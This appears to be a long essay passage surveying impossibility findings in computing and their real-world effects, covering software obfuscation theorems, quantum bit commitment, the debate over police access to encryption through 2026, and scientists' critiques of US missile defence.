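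- The adversary, A, is any efficient program that receives the code O(P) and outputs a single bit, such as a guess about whether P has some property.
- The simulator, S, is an efficient program that never sees any code. It knows how long P is, and it can choose inputs and read P's outputs.

O is a virtual black-box obfuscator if for every adversary there is a simulator such that, for every program P,

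|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|).

Here S^P means that S can query P, |P| is P's length, and ε is a function that eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If the condition holds, having the code gives the adversary practically no advantage over querying P. Barak and colleagues could have let the adversary output more than one bit, but that would have made the obfuscator's task harder and their impossibility theorem weaker.

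### The proof

Pick two random secret strings, a and b, each k bits long, and write two programs:

- C outputs b if its input is a. For any other input it outputs k zeros.
- D takes the code of another program as its input and runs that program on a. It outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that someone has obfuscated both. The argument then needs one more program, Z, which outputs k zeros whatever its input.

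1. An adversary who has the code of O(C) and O(D) can give the first to the second as input. Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so O(C) still turns a into b, and O(D) outputs 1.
2. If the adversary has O(Z) instead of O(C), the same procedure gives 0, unless b happens to consist entirely of zeros. The chance of that is 2⁻ᵏ.
3. A simulator that can only ask questions sees no difference between C and Z unless it guesses a. Questions to D don't help, because the simulator would have to submit a program that turns a into b without knowing either. Each attempt has a chance of about 2⁻ᵏ. If k is 128, a billion billion attempts succeed with a probability of roughly 3 in 10²¹.
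4. The adversary therefore almost always distinguishes C from Z and the simulator almost never does, which contradicts the definition.

Cleverer scrambling cannot prevent this, because the adversary never tries to read the code and only runs it.

The definition concerns one program and this argument uses two, so Barak and colleagues merged them. An extra input bit selects whether the merged program acts as C or as D. An adversary makes two copies of the obfuscated program, sets the bit differently in each, and feeds one copy to the other. This works for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to be its own input. For circuits, they designed a version of D that outputs an encryption of a and performs single logical operations on encrypted bits, so the adversary can evaluate C one gate at a time.

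The paper also rules out several obvious workarounds. The theorem still holds if the obfuscator can run for unlimited time, if its output may occasionally be wrong, or if it only has to hide one particular bit. Under widely believed assumptions, it holds even for very simple circuits. Some digital signature schemes are secure in normal use, but anyone can compute the secret key from any program that signs with it. Barak and colleagues concluded that the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscation is "inherently flawed".

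### What the theorem left open

C and D are strange programs that nobody would want to sell. *crypto question* (Daw, 2002) quotes a contributor to a cryptography mailing list who pointed out in March 2002 that the result need not apply to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice. In 2014, Brent Waters of the University of Texas at Austin told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Researchers Probe Security Through Obscurity*, that a virtual black box might be possible for almost every interesting program. Nobody knew how to identify these programs.

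There were reasons to doubt this. Goldwasser and Kalai had argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest probably cannot be obfuscated if the attacker also has related information from elsewhere. The clearest positive results were for very simple programs, such as a password checker that accepts exactly one input.

A more productive workaround was in the 2001 paper itself. Barak and colleagues defined a weaker goal, which they called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take any two programs P and Q that have the same length and compute the same function. O is an indistinguishability obfuscator if no efficient adversary can tell which of them it has obfuscated:

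|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(Q)) = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|).

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO, because it depends on telling C from Z, which compute different functions. Barak and colleagues also noted that iO is possible for an obfuscator with unlimited time. It can search all circuits of the same size as the input in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the right function, so it turns equivalent programs of the same size into the same circuit. It was not known whether an efficient method existed.

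It was not obvious why anyone would want an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO). To show that iO hides the key in the holiday email program, we seem to need an equivalent program that doesn't reveal the key. But Barak asks why, if we had such a program, we wouldn't just use it instead.

Cryptographers eventually found an answer that uses two keys. Senders encrypt every message under both keys and attach a proof that the two copies match. One version of the decryption program contains only key 1, and the other contains only key 2. Both check the proof before decrypting, so they give the same outputs. The version with key 2 can't reveal key 1 because it doesn't contain it. An attacker can't tell the obfuscated versions apart, so the version with key 1 can't reveal it either.

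### Did the theorem cause the quiet decade?

The 2010 version of the paper lists nine later papers on obfuscation, or about one a year. In a 2020 talk at the NTT Research Summit, Amit Sahai, one of the seven original authors, counted more than 100 papers on uses of iO alone, according to a transcript. The comparison is rough, since the nine papers were a selection and the hundred cover only one part of the field, but the increase was clearly large.

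The theorem probably contributed to the quiet period by discrediting the goal that had made obfuscation attractive. But researchers also lacked the tools for the alternative, iO. In 2009 Craig Gentry found the first plausibly secure fully homomorphic encryption, which allows people to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In 2012 Sanjam Garg, Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed "multilinear maps", a less secure but more flexible relative of it. A candidate for iO based on both followed in 2013, so researchers used the tools almost as soon as they had them. More interest in the problem might have produced the tools sooner, though nobody can check that.

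### From a candidate to a proof

The 2013 candidate came from Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Sahai and Waters. Its core represents a simple program as a sequence of matrices. The input determines which matrices to use, and their product M₁M₂…Mₖ gives the output. The obfuscator picks random invertible matrices R₁ to Rₖ₋₁ and publishes

M₁R₁, R₁⁻¹M₂R₂, R₂⁻¹M₃R₃, …, Rₖ₋₁⁻¹Mₖ.

When a user multiplies these, each R cancels with its inverse and the product is unchanged. The separate matrices look random until the last multiplication. A program with many possible inputs gives attackers more ways to attack, such as mixing steps that belong to different inputs, so the scheme adds more randomness and hides the matrix entries inside a multilinear map. The map lets users add and multiply hidden numbers, but they can test only whether the final result is zero. For complicated programs, the user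 runs a homomorphically encrypted copy, and a small obfuscated program checks the work and decrypts the answer.

The six inventors called their scheme a candidate because its security depended on new assumptions about multilinear maps. Barak notes that the paper that proposed the maps contained an attack showing that they failed some natural definitions of security, and that other researchers extended the attack. In 2016 Sahai, Eric Miles and Mark Zhandry published an attack on several obfuscation schemes that used the 2012 maps.

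In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced these foundations with a construction they proved secure if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of the problems, which cryptographers had studied since 2005, is to solve a large system of linear equations when each equation contains a small random error. In a later survey, they wrote that many of the assumptions behind earlier attempts had "turned out to be false", and reported that they had reduced their own list to three. iO is thus about as well supported as much of modern cryptography, although a large quantum computer would break one of its assumptions.

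None of this weakened the 2001 theorem, and iO has been used to extend it. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if iO exists, virtual black-box obfuscation fails for many more programs when the attacker has related information. These include every family of pseudorandom functions, keyed functions with random-looking outputs that cryptographers use constantly. This counts against the hope that virtual black-box obfuscation fails only for contrived programs.

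### Still far from practical

The only implementation that Barak knew of when he wrote his survey turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes. According to the short history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the output in one early line of constructions grew as s^10.92, where s is the program's size, until researchers reduced this to s⁵. Doubling the program's size therefore made the output about 1,900 times larger at first and 32 times larger later.

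The most visible attempt to make iO usable comes from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. The team wants to let a public blockchain process private data without trusting a committee to hold the keys. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table would do the same job.

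The team's software was also incomplete. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) told other researchers that the software encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, that one component could not be proven secure, and that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic.

Theory has moved faster. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one very slow step with simple matrix products. In the June 2026 revision, they estimate this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but another step now takes nearly all the time, and they still describe iO as "far from practical". Their scheme also needs a new assumption that they introduced, so it gives up some of the security that the 2020 construction had gained. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled the first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter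 of 2026.

### Who paid, and who never stopped

Government money quickly followed the 2013 candidate. In 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had backed symbolic AI as ARPA, called for proposals for its SafeWare programme. Route Fifty's *SafeWare puts DARPA in the hunt for unbreakable code* (2014) reported that the agency wanted obfuscation with "mathematically proven security properties" and excluded work that would only improve existing practice. SafeWare was to run for four years, but officials told MeriTalk (*darpa researchers begin hunt for unhackable code*) that products were probably 10 to 20 years away. Columbia University's *Indistinguishability obfuscation for secure software* announced that five researchers from different institutions had also joined forces to work on efficiency and firmer foundations. It described the underlying goal as "long thought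 by many to be impossible".

Companies released obfuscators without waiting for this research. From 2003, for example, Microsoft included a free edition of the obfuscator Dotfuscator with Visual Studio, its main set of programming tools. Such products rename variables, insert useless code and rearrange the rest. DARPA estimated that an attacker with basic tools needed about a day to undo the best methods available when SafeWare began. Garg told Communications of the ACM that practitioners needed obfuscation so badly that they were "willing to even use insecure tools" in the hope of some benefit.

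Weak obfuscation can be a reasonable choice for a vendor, who may be satisfied if a competitor needs a few weeks to copy a product. The theorem doesn't rule that out. The impossibility of a perfect safeguard therefore did not keep companies from shipping software with secrets in it, because they wanted to sell the software anyway and weak protection was cheap.

### Quantum bit commitment

An impossibility theorem about quantum bit commitment left researchers fewer ways around it. Bit commitment is the digital version of putting a prediction in a sealed envelope. Alice chooses 0 or 1 and gives Bob something that fixes her choice but that he can't read until she reveals it. In 1993 Gilles Brassard and three colleagues published a quantum protocol for this that they believed was provably unbreakable. In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved that no such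 protocol can be secure against cheaters with unlimited technology.

Their argument is that Alice can avoid making a real choice by keeping her part of the system entangled with Bob's. Let |ψ₀⟩ and |ψ₁⟩ be the joint states for the two possible bits. If Bob can't tell them apart, his part looks the same in both. Quantum mechanics then guarantees that there is an operation U that Alice can perform on her part alone, with

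(U ⊗ I)|ψ₀⟩ = |ψ₁⟩,

where I means that nothing happens to Bob's part. She can commit to 0 and switch to 1 just before she opens the envelope. If Bob can tell the states apart very slightly, her switch still works almost every time.

This result applies to every protocol that relies on quantum mechanics alone, so researchers could not hope, as they had with obfuscation, that the useful cases would fall outside it. They followed Lipton's advice and dropped an assumption, namely that only quantum mechanics limits what a cheater can physically do. Some later schemes assume that a cheater can't store much quantum information for long. Others, which Adrian Kent began to develop in 1999, place agents at distant sites and rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In 2013 a team demonstrated such a scheme between Geneva and Singapore. The commitment lasted about 15 milliseconds,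 and a longer one requires either more distance or repeated rounds of messages.

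## Encryption with built-in access for police

Since 1993, police and intelligence agencies in several democracies have asked companies to build encrypted products that only investigators with legal authority can open. Cryptographers have replied for almost as long that nobody knows how to do this safely on a large scale. Building the access is easy, but their finding rules out the safeguard of keeping everyone else out. Unlike in the case of obfuscation, where companies wanted to sell the risky product, governments are asking for this one, and the companies that would have to build it mostly don't want to.

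### What governments are asking for

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and the company that carries it sees scrambled data. The devices need a shared key that nobody else knows, and they can agree on one even while somebody is listening. In a simplified example, both phones start from two public numbers, 23 and 5. Alice's phone picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob's phone picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice's phone then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob's raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, the shared key, because both have in effect computed 5⁹⁰. An eavesdropper who saw 8 and 19 would have to find one of the secret numbers, which is easy here but hopeless on today's computers if the numbers have hundreds of digits.

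When the conversation ends, the phones can delete their private numbers, 6 and 15, and the shared key, 2. This provides "forward secrecy", which means that someone who steals a phone's keys next year can't use them to decrypt a recording of today's traffic. A court order to the company also produces nothing readable, because the company never had the key.

Officials want a way around encryption, usually called "exceptional access". According to *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), the US government in the 1990s wanted every encryption product to allow access to calls, messages and stored files within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge.

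### Why the Clipper chip failed

The Clipper chip was the first serious attempt to build police access into encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it for telephones, and the government announced it in April 1993. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. During a call, the chip also sent the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, use it to recover the conversation's key, and listen. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard.

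In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while defeating the police access. This was awkward for AT&T, which was making phones with the chip. But the flaw affected only police access, and the NSA could probably have fixed it in a later version.

Customers objected to phones with the Clipper chip because the US government held the keys. That made the phones especially hard to sell abroad, and free encryption software without government access already existed. Computer companies and civil liberties groups opposed the chip from the start. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer of the phones, and by 1996 the chip no longer mattered.

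Judging by the timing, the flaw could have played a part. In July 1994, weeks after newspapers reported Blaze's discovery, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would consider alternatives. But the alternatives were other ways of storing keys, such as with private firms, and the government pursued them for several more years. If the flaw had convinced officials that built-in access was unsafe, they would presumably have given up that goal along with the chip. Weak demand and industry opposition therefore seem to have mattered more than the flaw.

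Those problems also affected Clipper's successors. As Abelson and colleagues pointed out, callers who lose the key to a conversation can call again, so they have no reason to want a stored copy. Companies sometimes want spare keys to their own files, but prefer to hold these themselves. The US government tried to create demand by offering easier export licences to companies that promised to build in "key recovery", its new name for stored keys. About 30 companies formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which disbanded in 1999. Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* credits the cryptographers' report with helping to slow the government's push. The report may have helped, but software firms had also complained for years that the export rules were losing them foreign sales, and the government relaxed those rules in January 2000.

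### The cryptographers' case

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published the first edition of the key-recovery report in 1997. They argued that the problems came from the government's requirements rather than from any particular design.

The argument starts with the point that if police are to read a message later, somebody has to keep a key that the phones would otherwise have deleted, so users lose forward secrecy. Whoever stores keys for millions of people becomes an attractive target for thieves, spies and blackmailers. Splitting each key between two holders makes theft harder, but it at least doubles the holders' costs, and somebody must still combine the halves quickly when police ask, which creates a new target at the place where they are combined.

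Scale makes this worse. There were more than 800 encryption products in the world and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. For every request, the keyholder would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the right key, deliver it securely and record all this, within two hours. Suppose that each of 17,000 agencies had only a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting someone misuse its access. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one misuse in a year would be

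1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The remaining step in the 1997 argument is that key recovery adds many more parts to an encryption system. Researchers still keep finding serious flaws in ordinary encryption systems, which are fairly simple, and even the NSA had made mistakes with Clipper. Blaze told reporters that key-recovery systems were "extraordinarily hard to design" and to operate safely, and that they would make an almost free technology expensive, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997).

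Most of the same people returned to the question when the US and British governments renewed their demands. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) repeated the points about storage and complexity and added one about borders. A messaging app may have users in 100 countries. If its maker builds in access for American police, the Chinese and Russian governments will ask for the same, and the maker has no technical way to serve only governments that respect the law.

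Later events have supported the cryptographers. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* describes several attacks that exploited interception systems. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone's Greek exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US telephone companies, including their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. US cybersecurity officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Both cases involved access built for the police, though neither involved a store of encryption keys.

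All this is a finding of infeasibility rather than a theorem. A system with an extra reader has an extra way in, almost by definition, but nobody has proved how much risk this must add. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a secure system of the required size was "beyond the experience and current competency of the field". They conceded that small systems are not hard to build, and left policymakers to weigh the benefits against the costs. Officials could therefore accept the whole argument and still hope for better engineering.

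### Officials' replies and limited designs

Many officials took that view. Preneel quotes a 2018 reply in which Christopher Wray, then director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), argued that people who can develop driverless cars should surely be able to design secure devices that can also be accessed with a court order. This argument is weak because solving one hard problem is little evidence that another can be solved.

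In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation as an extra participant. Nobody would have to store keys or change the encryption. But the app would have to hide the investigator, so users could no longer rely on it to show who was in a conversation. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that the officials expected the details of any such scheme to become public, and didn't think that criminals would simply switch services.

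Some researchers outside government have proposed ways for police to unlock phones they have already seized. In a scheme by Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, each phone stores its own passcode in a form that only the manufacturer can decrypt. Police with the phone and a warrant send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, and unlocking the phone this way permanently disables normal use. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, published a design in which police must also keep the phone for some time, such as three days, before they can unlock it.

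These designs work around the 1997 finding by giving up secrecy, speed and remote access. A thief who stole the manufacturer's key would still need each victim's phone, which rules out mass surveillance. Critics replied that the manufacturer would use a very valuable key thousands of times a year, and that attackers have repeatedly broken the kind of protected chip these schemes rely on. In a 2019 study, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered seized phones the most promising area for agreement. Limited access of this kind may well work, but it would not let police read messages as people send them.

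### Scanning before encryption

More recently, governments have become interested in client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. A child protection organisation compiles a list of "fingerprints", short codes computed from known abuse images. The phone computes the same kind of code for each of the user's pictures and looks for a match. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format hardly changes its fingerprint, so the phone can also recognise altered copies. In August 2021 Apple announced a system like this for photos that users upload to its iCloud storage service.

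Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, objected that the software compares codes regardless of what they represent, so whoever controls the list could add political images without users being able to tell. People who know how the matching works can also alter pictures to avoid it. Any such system also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one picture in a million, a service whose users send a billion pictures a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. The researchers found "no design space" in which scanning would help police substantially without "unduly" risking everyone else's privacy and security. Whether a risk is undue is partly a judgement, on which officials can reasonably differ from cryptographers.

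Levy and Robinson disagreed, writing in a 2022 paper that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. Apple had tried to address the worry about the list by using only fingerprints that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. But it postponed the plan after a month of protests and dropped it in December 2022.

### "Technically feasible" in British law

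The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to look for child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. The technology used for this must meet accuracy standards approved by a government minister. While Parliament was debating the bill, the messaging service Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would not comply.

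On 6 September 2023 a junior minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where this was technically feasible and the technology met the accuracy standards. Many newspapers reported this as a retreat. The government denied that its policy had changed, and the Act became law the following month with the scanning power intact.

The assurance works somewhat like the laws that forbid new nuclear plants until there is a solution for their waste, but it is much weaker because it is a minister's description of the power and does not appear in the section that creates the power. It is also unclear what has to be feasible. Apple had already shown that a company can build software that scans a phone. The cryptographers found that nobody can do this without making users less safe, so their finding blocks an order only if "feasible" includes safety. Ofcom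 began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024.

### Britain's order to Apple

The UK used a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, against Apple. When Apple gave up scanning, it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. The government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice" under the Act, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Act requires ministers to consider technical feasibility, but removing a security feature is always feasible, and Apple withdrew this one from British users in February 2025.

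The outcome fits the cryptographers' argument well. Apple did not offer the government a version of the feature that only investigators could open. Any access Britain gained came from weakening protection for every British customer.

Britain later narrowed its demand, though probably for diplomatic reasons. Martin reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of the British notice, and that President Trump compared it to something you hear about with China. According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), Britain limited its demand to UK users after losing that dispute in 2025, and Apple challenged the new version too. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed for the first time that a notice exists. It has not yet considered whether the notice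 is lawful, and a hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and only has to remain able to do so. Users outside the UK could still turn on the feature in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

### The EU's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents named it "Chat Control". After years of disagreement, the member states' governments agreed in November 2025 on a version without compulsory scanning, according to reports collected in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

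Negotiations with the European Parliament have since focused on voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages, which Google, Meta, Microsoft and others already do under temporary rules that last until April 2028. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to look for known images, new images and adults approaching children. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, and to require a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

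For much of 2026, encrypted messages seemed safe from scanning. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a provisional agreement to exclude them, and the temporary rules explicitly do so. The cryptographers' warnings probably helped, since Parliament had made this protection a condition for discussing detection. But France's representative described the exclusion as a concession to Parliament, which suggests that at least some governments accepted it without being persuaded.

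The agreement was in doubt by early December. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a page by a long-standing opponent of the law (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December.

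### What the finding achieved

Governments have obtained far less built-in access than they wanted. End-to-end encryption has meanwhile spread much further than they wanted, reaching a billion WhatsApp users in 2016. The cryptographers' finding deserves some credit for this, but companies also had commercial reasons. Customers like privacy, and Abelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that encryption may save money, because a company that can't see messages needs fewer people to check them. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators. It is hard to know how much the finding would have slowed an industry that wanted to build the access.

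The clearest effect has been to narrow the law. A 2018 Australian law lets the government order companies to help investigators but forbids it to demand a "systemic weakness", roughly what the cryptographers had warned about. The EU's provisional exclusion of encrypted messages is similar. Neither Australia nor the EU gave up on access, and both protections depend on how officials interpret or renegotiate the text.

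The finding has also led governments to pay for attempts to overcome it. In 2021 the British government gave five projects up to £85,000 each to develop ways to detect child abuse material in encrypted services. An academic centre that evaluated the prototypes for the government concluded that such monitoring could not guarantee the confidentiality of users' messages. The Online Safety Act nevertheless passed a few months later. In 2025 the European Commission promised a "technology roadmap" on encryption to look for ways to give police lawful access.

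In 2015, Abelson and colleagues asked legislators to insist on a concrete technical proposal before passing any law on access. The British Parliament legislated before it had one. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop suitable scanning technology if none exists.

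## Missile defence from 1968 to 2026

The United States has spent money on defences against long-range nuclear missiles since 1957, and for most of that time well-known scientists have argued that the defences would not work. The American Physical Society, the main American organisation of physicists, estimated in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) that the total cost was about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, and said that nobody had shown any of the resulting systems to be effective against a realistic attack. Most of the critics' findings rule out a capability, as Bar-Hillel's did for translation, and the government was again both the funder and the customer, which should have made the work fairly easy to stop. The findings sometimes helped to shrink or redirect a programme, but the longest pause in deployment came with a treaty, and the government is now planning the most ambitious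 system in decades.

### Three chances to hit a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. For the first three to five minutes, the boost phase, its engines burn and leave a bright plume that satellites can easily see. To hit the missile during this phase, an interceptor fired from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 km of the meeting point, fly at 5 km a second or more, and take off less than a minute after sensors detect the launch, according to the American Physical Society. North Korea's Hwasong-18 leaves even less time because its solid fuel burns for only about 170 seconds. To protect Boston, an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. The society found no base from which an interceptor could reach a missile launched from north-western or north-central North Korea in time,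 even with no time spent deciding whether to fire.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender more time, but without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release dozens of metal-coated balloons, put the warhead inside one of them, or break the last rocket stage into pieces that look similar on radar. An interceptor's heat sensor detects these objects only about a minute before impact, and they appear as points of light until the last few seconds.

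The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, and lasts less than a minute. The air slows light decoys and so exposes them, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor therefore has to be very close to the warhead's target, and can protect a city but not a country.

The only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs works in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and between 1999 and 2024 its interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests. Suppose that each interceptor has the same 55% chance in a war and that failures are independent. Four interceptors would then destroy a warhead with a probability of

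1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96,

and the chance of stopping ten warheads this way would be about two in three. Both assumptions are generous. The testers scripted the tests, and a shared design flaw or a convincing decoy would make all four interceptors miss together.

Decoys also ruin the arithmetic of cost. The military would fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be the warhead. A single missile that released one warhead and ten good decoys would present 11 objects, and firing four interceptors at each would use up all 44. At about $70 million apiece, that is $3.1 billion worth of interceptors against one missile and ten balloons. More generally, if the defender fires n interceptors at each object, each costs c, and every warhead comes with d decoys that the defender can't tell from it, then each warhead the attacker adds forces the defender to spend another

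n(1 + d)c.

Unless this is less than the attacker's cost, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence.

### Why a defence that fails can still be dangerous

A missile defence that doesn't work can still frighten the other side, which can't be sure that it doesn't work or that it won't in ten years. A major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and its designers want it to last at least another, so military planners have to guess what defences they will face 20 years ahead, and they tend to assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, and the American Physical Society considers worry about missile defences an important reason, though one of several. The arms race starts immediately, even though a defence against nuclear missiles has to be almost perfect to give decisive protection.

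Critics also worried that an imperfect defence might lead each side to think it had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Such a defence would fail against a full attack but might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked.

Recent events fit the arms-race argument reasonably well. President Vladimir Putin of Russia presented a nuclear-powered underwater drone and several other new weapons as ways around American defences, and the US Defense Department reports that China justifies its work on decoys and gliding warheads in the same way. Both countries might have wanted some of these weapons anyway. The society also acknowledged that a limited defence could help, for example by deterring a small attack or reducing its damage, but left the overall judgement to policymakers.

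### Bethe, Garwin and the ABM Treaty

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a "light" defence against the few missiles that China was expected to have in the 1970s. Its interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons and advised the government, attacked the plan in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that even a new nuclear power could defeat such a system with decoys, clouds of metal wire, jamming or a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, and that building it would intensify the arms race.

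High-altitude explosions are still a serious problem. The American Physical Society cites the 1968 article on this point and gives the example of a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km. This would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

Congress still funded Sentinel in 1968. Opposition grew when the Army began choosing sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, because many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Physicists testified against Safeguard too, but a proposal to block it failed in the Senate that August on a 50–50 vote.

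In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later agreement reduced the limit to one site. The United States completed its site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. It did not deploy another defence against ICBMs until 2004.

Deployment slowed greatly, and the physicists deserve part of the credit because they had made the case against a nationwide defence respectable in Congress and among officials. Angry suburban residents also contributed, and the treaty gave the United States limits on Soviet defences in return for limits on its own. The argument that missile defences were dangerous was probably essential too, since nobody needs a treaty to ban a system that everyone is sure will never work. Each government accepted limits because it feared that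 the other's defence might partly work, or that its own defence would lead the other to build more missiles as a precaution.

### Parnas's case against the software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was to use weapons in space and on the ground, which computers would have to coordinate. The SDI office set up a panel to identify the computing problems. One of its members, David Parnas, had studied software engineering for more than 20 years and had spent eight of them working on software for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He stressed that he had never objected to defence research in general.

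Parnas began by asking why software is less reliable than bridges or radios. Engineers describe most older products with continuous functions, so a small change in the load or the voltage causes a small change in behaviour. An engineer can therefore test a few points and predict the behaviour between them. Software has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity, so a program can be right in one case and badly wrong in the next. Computer hardware also has many states, but unlike software, it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely.

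Useful software exists anyway because programmers find its errors by trial and error. They release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough for management to accept, and they keep repairing it afterwards. Parnas pointed out that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make such repairs, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

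He argued that missile defence would deprive programmers of everything that makes this method work:

- The program has to recognise missiles and decoys whose characteristics the enemy can change on the day of the attack.
- The enemy will destroy or jam some of the sensors, weapons and computers, and nobody can predict which.
- Calculations must finish by strict deadlines, but the amount of calculation depends on the attack, so programmers can't work out the worst case beforehand.
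- The war would be over too quickly for anyone to find an error and correct it.
- Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before it is needed.

The last point, about testing, matters most. A realistic test would require a large nuclear attack by an enemy using its real decoys and tactics. Simulated attacks can't reveal the dangerous errors, which involve conditions the simulation's designers didn't think of. Even when realistic tests are possible, as with aircraft, showing extreme reliability can take an impractical number of them. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive realistic testing. He concluded that the builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded.

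This infeasibility finding applies only to verification, because an untested defence could still happen to work. Parnas went further and wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he didn't expect 20 years of research to change this.

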